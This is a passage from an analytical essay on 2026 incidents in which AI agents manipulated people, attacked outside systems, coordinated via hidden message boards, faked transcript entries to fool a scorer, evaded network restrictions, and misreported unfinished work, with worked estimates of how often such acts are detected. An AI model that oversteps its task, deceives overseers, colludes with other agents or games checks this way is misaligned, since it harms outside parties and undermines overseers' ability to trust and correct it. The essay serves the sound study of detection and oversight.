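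A public project is also a bad place for a manipulator who needs to avoid attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people look at a proposed change and each has a 3% chance of spotting the malware. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 78%, compared with 3% if only one engineer saw it in a private message. The agent also sent private emails, but the change itself had to be public.

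The agent's choice of target was worse than any of this. The network in the test had no connection with myNetwork, so the agent would have been no closer to the flag even if the maintainers had believed everything it said.

It's less clear that the agent was hiding from AISI. It described its plan for the fake endorsement in reasoning that AISI could read, and it seems to have used Tor to get past GitHub's checks, not AISI's. On this evidence, the agent manipulated people without scheming. Some of its crudeness therefore came from not trying to hide from AISI, and a schemer with the same social skills might have left AISI less evidence.

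### Whether the model thought the people were real

If the model really believed the maintainers were part of the exercise, its behaviour was closer to playing an impostor in *Among Us* than to deceiving real people. It would then show what the model can do, but not that the model tends to manipulate real people without being asked.

In August, AISI couldn't say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the model thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it continued to treat the developers as part of the test. These beliefs are compatible, because a test's designers could put invented developers on the real GitHub.

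In October, AISI published a much closer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful change and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, or that the internet was real. In some trials, the model continued its task with a simulator in place of the internet. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

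Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications, on average, before it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers then added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these runs did not include a completed attack.

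The ban had a large effect, but with only 25 runs, the true rate under the ban could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Information about who would get hurt made no difference. If the model had attacked the maintainer only because it thought he was simulated, it should have stopped once it could see that he was real. A sincere mistake is therefore not enough to explain the attack, and the incident is some evidence of what Mythos 5 tends to do.

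The model may have gone ahead without weighing the harm. A direct question about harm makes a model think about it, which an agent busy with a task may never do. The models that kept attacking explicitly reasoned about harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of their attacking runs, depending on the model. Either way, an engineer who asks an agent whether faking an approval would be wrong, and gets the right answer, has learned little about whether it will fake one.

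Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between words and conduct in five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not in Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which never continued the attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight or absent in the others.

### Motivated reasoning

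Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, by which they mean that it wrongly concluded that its approach to its task was safe and acceptable when it should have weighed the evidence. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 used more of them per answer than any other model in the comparison.

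In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as a sign that somebody had planted the maintainer for the exercise, though many human programmers have such a file. In 17%, it argued that a responsible designer would never make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in dispute. In 12%, it treated the year, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although that was the actual year.

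All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of motive than it may seem, because he was real, and bad arguments were more likely to support the false conclusion. A better test would include a simulated maintainer and a task that the model could finish only if he was real, to see whether the bad arguments would then support the conclusion that he was real.

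Two other findings are more persuasive. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated the longer it worked on the task, although the evidence didn't support this claim. The researchers suspect that training which rewards finished tasks may favour models that believe whatever lets them finish. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they know little about how the models were trained.

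Such reasoning can get past a monitor that looks for bad intentions, as can the excuses of the small chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident. Anthropic had called the problem "biased reasoning" in a September review of several such incidents.

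Motivated reasoning could therefore make a system harder to catch without making it better at dealing with people. It can also make the system clumsier, because an agent that sees signs of a planted target everywhere will waste effort on the wrong people, as this one did. A schemer would need to know who is real, who is watching and who can help it, and a habit of believing what is convenient would often mislead it.

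Anthropic published its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI, and agreed that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs and that these affected real people and organisations. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes the conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to hacking incidents.

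The claim about immediate flagging could be true even if motivated reasoning sometimes fools a monitor, because fake accounts and malware are easy to notice whatever the model writes about them. But Anthropic made the model and AISI ran the test, so each has an interest in defending its own work. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, which evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

### How other models behaved

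Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each one, the model began with a summary of failed attempts and could attack somebody outside the challenge. A typical attack progressed from investigating an outsider to creating a fake identity and then trying to deliver harmful code.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
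|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but seemingly for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. Opus 4.8 also gave up for practical reasons, and its long reasoning often ran out of room before the test ended, so its 8% may be too low. If a model holds back mainly because it can't create an email account, a more capable successor with the same attitude will be more dangerous. The researchers think this may partly explain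 why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

The improvement in Anthropic's later models is harder to interpret, because they were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI says it can't confidently credit the training. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were made up. It might have behaved differently on the real internet.

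### Whether it only did what it was asked

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that achieve a goal as stated but not as intended, and here AISI had given agents that were capable hackers a hard target and an open internet connection. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

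AISI's mistakes support Mitchell's view. In a number of runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. An agent given an apparently impossible task might reasonably infer that its instructions permit more than they seem to. But AISI adds that in some runs agents behaved this way even with the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended.

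Mitchell's explanation fits the hacking better than the manipulation. A security consultant hired to break into one company's network wouldn't take this as permission to invent an engineer and discredit a student who had never heard of the company. When AISI's researchers asked, Mythos 5 could also say that the attack was out of bounds, so it didn't simply misunderstand the request.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is more worried by how often agents take useful routes that nobody authorised. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, so he suspects that the problem is hard to fix and doesn't come from any single company's methods. He told Scientific American that developers stand to gain billions of dollars by getting rid of it and still haven't managed to. The October results partly support him. Six of the eight models tried to deliver harmful code at least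 once, and they came from two developers. But their rates ranged from 0.3% to 60%, which suggests that something about training or capability makes a large difference. Hobbhahn says the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

Mitchell and Hobbhahn can both be right, because Mitchell is explaining why the agent did it and Hobbhahn how hard it will be to stop. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a growing number of cases of "genie-like behavior", in which an AI grants a wish in a way that nobody expected. His comparison covers both points, since a genie can be dangerous without an agenda of its own and it can be very hard to word a wish safely.

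This limits what the incident can tell us about a system with long-term aims of its own. The July agent was, in effect, trying to finish an exercise, and AISI reading its reasoning afterwards did not set back that goal. A system trying to survive would have had reason to be more careful, and perhaps not to attempt manipulation at all. The incident is therefore better evidence about what happens when a capable agent will use any means to finish a task than about a treacherous turn.

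### Two agents from February 2026

In February 2026, an agent known as MJ Rathbun tried a more openly hostile approach. It ran on OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. Anthropic reports that the agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

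The attack resembled Anthropic's blackmail scenario in that an agent used pressure after failing to get what it wanted by ordinary means. But a blackmailer offers silence in return for cooperation, and an agent that has already published its attack has much less to offer. Publication also shows everyone what the agent is doing, whereas the July agent at least tried to make its pressure look like independent opinion. A personal attack can still do damage without winning the argument, because a maintainer may be slower to reject the next agent's work if he expects another article about himself.

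That same month, software projects accepted contributions from an agent called "Kai Gritun". If the code was good, accepting it was sensible, and the case alone isn't evidence of manipulation. But the patient system in the invented example also won over its engineer by doing useful work. The July agent arrived at myNetwork as a stranger with a harmful change. If miraholt31 had first spent two months fixing real bugs there, Demir would have been accusing a trusted contributor and might have found his own doubts much harder to dismiss.

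## How easily agents' misconduct is detected

AISI took about a day and a half to stop the agent that had invented Lena Brandt, but crude misconduct is not always caught that quickly. In other cases from 2026, agents did things that anyone reading their logs would have recognised as wrong, and nobody noticed for months.

An act is crude if people would easily recognise it once they looked, but how long it goes undetected also depends on how often they look. Suppose an agent steals a password and its log plainly records the theft. A reviewer has a 5% chance of opening that log in any given week, and a 90% chance of recognising the theft when she does. She will take 1/(0.05 × 0.9), or about 22 weeks, on average to catch it. If she opened the log every week, but the theft was subtle enough that she had only a 30% chance of recognising it each time, she would catch it in a little over three weeks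 on average.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident of the year involved agents that hardly tried to hide from people. On 8 July, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that roughly a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and that OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying anyway.

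OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some found they could leave messages there as folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them for using the shortcut, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented such a check.

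At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the faking was on a small scale. When agents explained in their reasoning why they wanted to tamper, their aim was always to trick the scorer, never people. They also showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, where they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

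A person reading those chains of thought would have understood the plan at once. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own system was responsible. Arguably worse, agents had already gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, according to an OpenAI finding quoted by Platformer.

The message board wasn't new either. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three successive networks of communicating agents, the first of which began in May. Each ended and another replaced it, while people at OpenAI remained largely unaware of the scale of the activity. Security experts told Axios they were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to detect such escapes as they happened (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026).

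### How the agents recruited one another

The message board also shows agents persuading other agents. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and in many cases it appointed a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and talk them into experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One recruiter's message, which ended with "please honor commit", argued that its target had already seen the forbidden flag and so had nothing to lose, while the experiment could save hundreds of others.

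This is competent persuasion, because the recruiter chose a target with little to lose, gave it a reason to help and reminded it of a promise. It may also have been honest, since the agents believed that seeing the flag would disqualify them. But the target was easy to persuade. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. An engineer guarding a password has no such inclination, so the episode is little evidence of how well these agents could manipulate her.

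Human conspiracies are fragile partly because any member can go to the police. If each of 700 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in a thousand. But agents that run on the same model don't make independent decisions, so a plot among 700 of them might be about as secure as a plot among two or three people.

### How long other cases took

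Several other cases became public after the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) dates many of them. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes the case involving a cryptocurrency test network, and SiliconANGLE describes agents' use of a German wiki. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that in October agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff but did not reach private data, and the Russian site AndreyEx gives the sequence of events.

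| What the agents did | Whether they hid it | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked Hugging Face from 11 July | They faked some records to fool a scorer | Hugging Face | Days, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Used a German wiki as a message board | Some messages gave tips on avoiding detection | A moderator, in June | It became public in September |
| Got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June | Unclear | Apparently OpenAI | It became public after 98 days |
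| Spent someone else's test-network funds on 26 June | The agent left it out of its report | OpenAI | 91 days |
| Broke into outside organisations in four incidents at Anthropic | No | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | About seven months for an incident in January |
| Broke into three companies during a Google test in May | Unclear | Unclear | About four months, until a newspaper asked Google about it |
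| Sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July | The tip itself was false | Anthropic disclosed it | It became public after 83 days |
| Tried and failed to hack Canada's national archive on 28 May and 9 June | Unclear | Transluce, an outside research group | 123 and 111 days, until Transluce reported it |
| Probed Epoch AI's website from 20 October | They posed as Epoch AI staff, engineers and auditors | Epoch AI | Apparently the same day |

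Some of these delays are measured to when the public found out, so they may overstate how long an act went unnoticed, because a company can know about an incident for weeks before disclosing it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees began visiting the German wiki after the agents left, and Willison asks whether OpenAI tried to cover the matter up. It also isn't always certain who was responsible. Transluce couldn't confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had already attributed to OpenAI's agents.

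Still, organisations that were watching their own systems discovered misconduct most quickly. Epoch AI noticed the October agents while they were at work, and so did the wiki's moderator, who deleted their messages and then saw the agents create backup pages. Developers searching their old records took the longest to discover misconduct.

The test-network case gives the best measure of how long a crude act can go undetected, because the dates of both the act and its discovery are public. An OpenAI research model needed cryptocurrency for a task on Sepolia, a network where developers test software with coins that have no monetary value. The free sources of coins didn't work for it, so it wrote a script that used publicly known recovery phrases to get into other accounts. It found one with enough coins, considered whether using them was ethical, concluded that they were "effectively abandoned",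 and spent some. Its final report didn't mention where the coins came from.

The deception was crude. The agent left the awkward part out of its final report, which would have raised no suspicion, but its reasoning recorded everything, and a reader could have found the omission there in a few minutes. Detection took 91 days because OpenAI didn't look until September. Nobody lost any money, but three months would be far too long if an agent had spent real funds or copied a password. After the AISI incident, Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

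### Noticing something without understanding it

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form falsely suggesting that it might have information about a case. The tip went to spam, so it neither reached the police nor alerted anyone to the model's misconduct. Anyone who saw it there would have taken it for an ordinary nuisance message rather than an AI system's lie about a murder.

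Anthropic itself at first misread its models' breaches of outside organisations. When it announced three of the breaches on 30 July, it accepted the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In its later review, Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. As in the AISI incident, clearer signs that it wasn't in a simulation barely changed what Mythos 5 did, but here it stopped once the evidence was unambiguous.

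The review also found a small sign of concealment. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the models did not try to conceal evidence of their actions in any of the incidents. Both findings could be true, because a model can be less than candid when questioned without having tried to hide evidence.

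The agents at Epoch AI were easy to notice and understand. The research company Trajectory Labs had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and had repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. About 40 agents started looking for administrator passwords and private records on Epoch AI's website. When Epoch AI saw the activity, it set up a hotline through which agents could write to its staff, and received 487 messages in three hours. In some of them, agents claimed to be Epoch AI staff, which was unlikely to work because they were writing to the staff themselves.

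The agents' technical work was much better. Trajectory Labs found the activity in its logs and told Epoch AI the next morning, and they agreed to move the tests to a copy of the website. By 23 October, some agents had recognised the copy, found the real site's address and connected to it directly. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Epoch AI couldn't verify this. If that's right, a model can be good at getting round a network restriction but very bad at impersonating a colleague. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November.

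### Misreporting in ordinary work

Most misconduct by agents probably never becomes an incident. The Claude models that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used often presented unfinished work as finished. He thinks that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it. When a model skips part of a task, its report often contains a long list of what it did do, sometimes with tick marks. If the omission appears at all, it may be in a section on limitations, in words that don't make clear that the model simply skipped the work.

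Asking a second AI to check the work helps, but the model can influence the check. Greenblatt found that when a model launched its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that led to a much less critical review. If a reviewer did raise a problem, the model often replied that the missing part could be left for future work, or claimed to be short of time when it wasn't. These excuses often satisfied AI reviewers. A mere hint of a problem from a human had more effect on the model than an AI reviewer's criticism.

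Greenblatt also found that runs in which a model cheated and overstated its results often achieved less but looked better. The ordinary precaution of having an agent attempt a hard task several times and keeping the best-looking attempt can therefore make a user more likely to end up with one that cheated. If each attempt has a one-in-five chance of involving cheating, and cheating always looks better, a user who chooses from five attempts has a 67% chance of picking one that cheated.

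One researcher's experience can't show how often ordinary users meet the problem, but *Agents of Chaos* describes something similar. Twenty researchers interacted with agents for two weeks, and in several cases they found that an agent had reported finishing a task when the state of the computer system showed it hadn't. Some of these reports may have been honest mistakes.

People are unlikely to catch much of this misconduct in their ordinary work. Suppose an engineer receives 200 reports a month from her agent, and 20 of them overstate what the agent did. If she checks one report in 20 and recognises a false claim 80% of the time, she will catch an average of 0.8 misleading reports a month, or 4% of them. She could easily believe that her agent was honest apart from an occasional lapse.

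### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The known cases of 2026 make agents look clumsy, because people are more likely to detect crude acts than skilled ones. Suppose agents commit 100 crude acts and 20 skilled ones, and people detect 90% of the crude acts but only 10% of the skilled ones. The record then contains 90 crude acts and 2 skilled ones, so skilled acts make up 2% of the record even though they were 17% of all the acts committed.

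The record alone can't show how many skilled acts occurred, because that depends on what share of them people detect. Two recorded skilled acts imply about 20 in total if people detect one in ten, but about 200 if they detect one in a hundred. Nobody knows the real rate, and it would be very hard to measure, since a developer can't count deceptions it hasn't noticed.

Incident reporting also relies largely on publicly available information, which, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out, leaves out things like an agent's chain of thought and browsing history. Outsiders are therefore most likely to learn about acts that affect someone outside the company, such as an attack on a website. If an agent persuades one of its developer's engineers to hand over a password, only the engineer, her colleagues and whoever reads the logs could notice. Public records are thus least likely to include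 manipulation of the developer's own staff, which is the kind that matters most for an early misaligned system.

### What later searches found

One reply is that developers keep transcripts and can search all of them, even if nobody complained. Anthropic has done this most extensively. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and found the January incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

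This is good evidence against a large number of hidden break-ins of the same sort at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about skilled deception. The search found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about, but four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 40%, and none of the four had been concealed. The scan also began by looking for things like public web addresses, so it would have discarded a transcript in which a model deceived an employee without going online.

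The transcripts can also mislead AI reviewers, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Searches of complete logs also depend on the logs being accurate, and some of the Hugging Face transcripts were inaccurate.

Other searches did find more cases. OpenAI found the test-network spending during its later review, and also that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with several US government websites. The researchers who discovered the German wiki had asked Kimi K3, another AI model, which kinds of old website would let an agent leave messages, and then checked its suggestions. After Reuters reported the discovery, volunteers kept finding more sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

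The additional cases mostly resemble the earlier ones: break-ins, shortcuts and unapproved messages by agents that generally left their reasoning or messages where somebody could read them. If skilled manipulation of people were common, a thorough search should have found at least some of it. If the logs contained 20 skilled acts and searchers had a 20% chance of recognising each, the chance of finding none would be about 1%. If they had only a 5% chance of recognising each, it would be 36%. The searches therefore make widespread skilled manipulation less likely, unless searchers would miss nearly all of it.

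In the worked example, searching the logs would reduce the bias but not remove it. Suppose a search finds 5 of the 10 crude acts that people missed and 3 of the 18 skilled ones. The record would then contain 95 crude acts and 5 skilled ones. The skilled share would rise from 2% to 5%, still well below the true 17%.

METR concluded that the agents developers use inside their own companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning that they kept running without authorisation, but couldn't have avoided human detection indefinitely. This summary of METR's conclusion comes from Trajectory Labs' *Could Frontier Labs’ Internal Agents Already Go Rogue?*, which announces a talk by METR's Thomas Broadley. The conclusion is more reassuring about a system that needs years to carry out its plans than about one that needs a week, given how long some of the acts in the table went unnoticed.

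### Whether being caught makes later systems safer

Crude failures can make later systems safer by leading people to look harder for misconduct and by showing developers what to fix. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, some researchers started searching for agents online. Anthropic added tests based on its own incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and tried newer models on a simulation of what Mythos 5 had done. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.

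The opposing argument is that developers correct only the misconduct they catch, so what they miss remains after each round of correction. Redwood Research describes how this could favour schemers. Training rewards some models for cheating, and developers then choose training methods whose models behave well in ordinary use. A model that cheats in training but behaves well wherever users might notice would pass both stages. A scheming model could do this, but so could other kinds of model.

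Continuing the worked example for another round shows both effects. Suppose that correction prevents exactly the acts that people detected, so that next time there are 10 crude acts and 18 skilled ones. The total has fallen from 120 to 28, but about 64% of the remaining acts are skilled, and people will detect only about 11 of the 28. The number of recorded acts will have fallen by 88% and the true number by only 77%, so the developer will overestimate its progress.

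This assumes that corrected crude acts disappear, but some might become skilled acts if a model learns to do the same thing less visibly. In the example, correction removes 2 skilled acts and 90 crude ones, so the number of skilled acts will rise if more than 2 of those 90 crude acts, or about 2%, become skilled. Training against visible misconduct could therefore reduce total misconduct while increasing the number of skilled acts, which matter most. In the early experiments, some models learned to produce outputs that a monitor missed, which shows that crude acts can become skilled but not how often this happens.

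Developers can reduce this risk by correcting the cause of misconduct and measuring the result with a test they did not use to make the correction. Anthropic found that more training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. This is better evidence of improvement than a fall in recorded incidents, although a model that recognised the evaluation could still behave differently elsewhere.

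Changing an agent's environment doesn't teach it to hide its misconduct, but it doesn't change the agent's tendencies either. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have occurred if it had actually cut its tests off from the internet. When Trajectory Labs moved its agents to an environment without internet access, they could no longer reach Epoch AI, but in all three runs that finished, they disabled a dummy control that supposedly blocked their network access.
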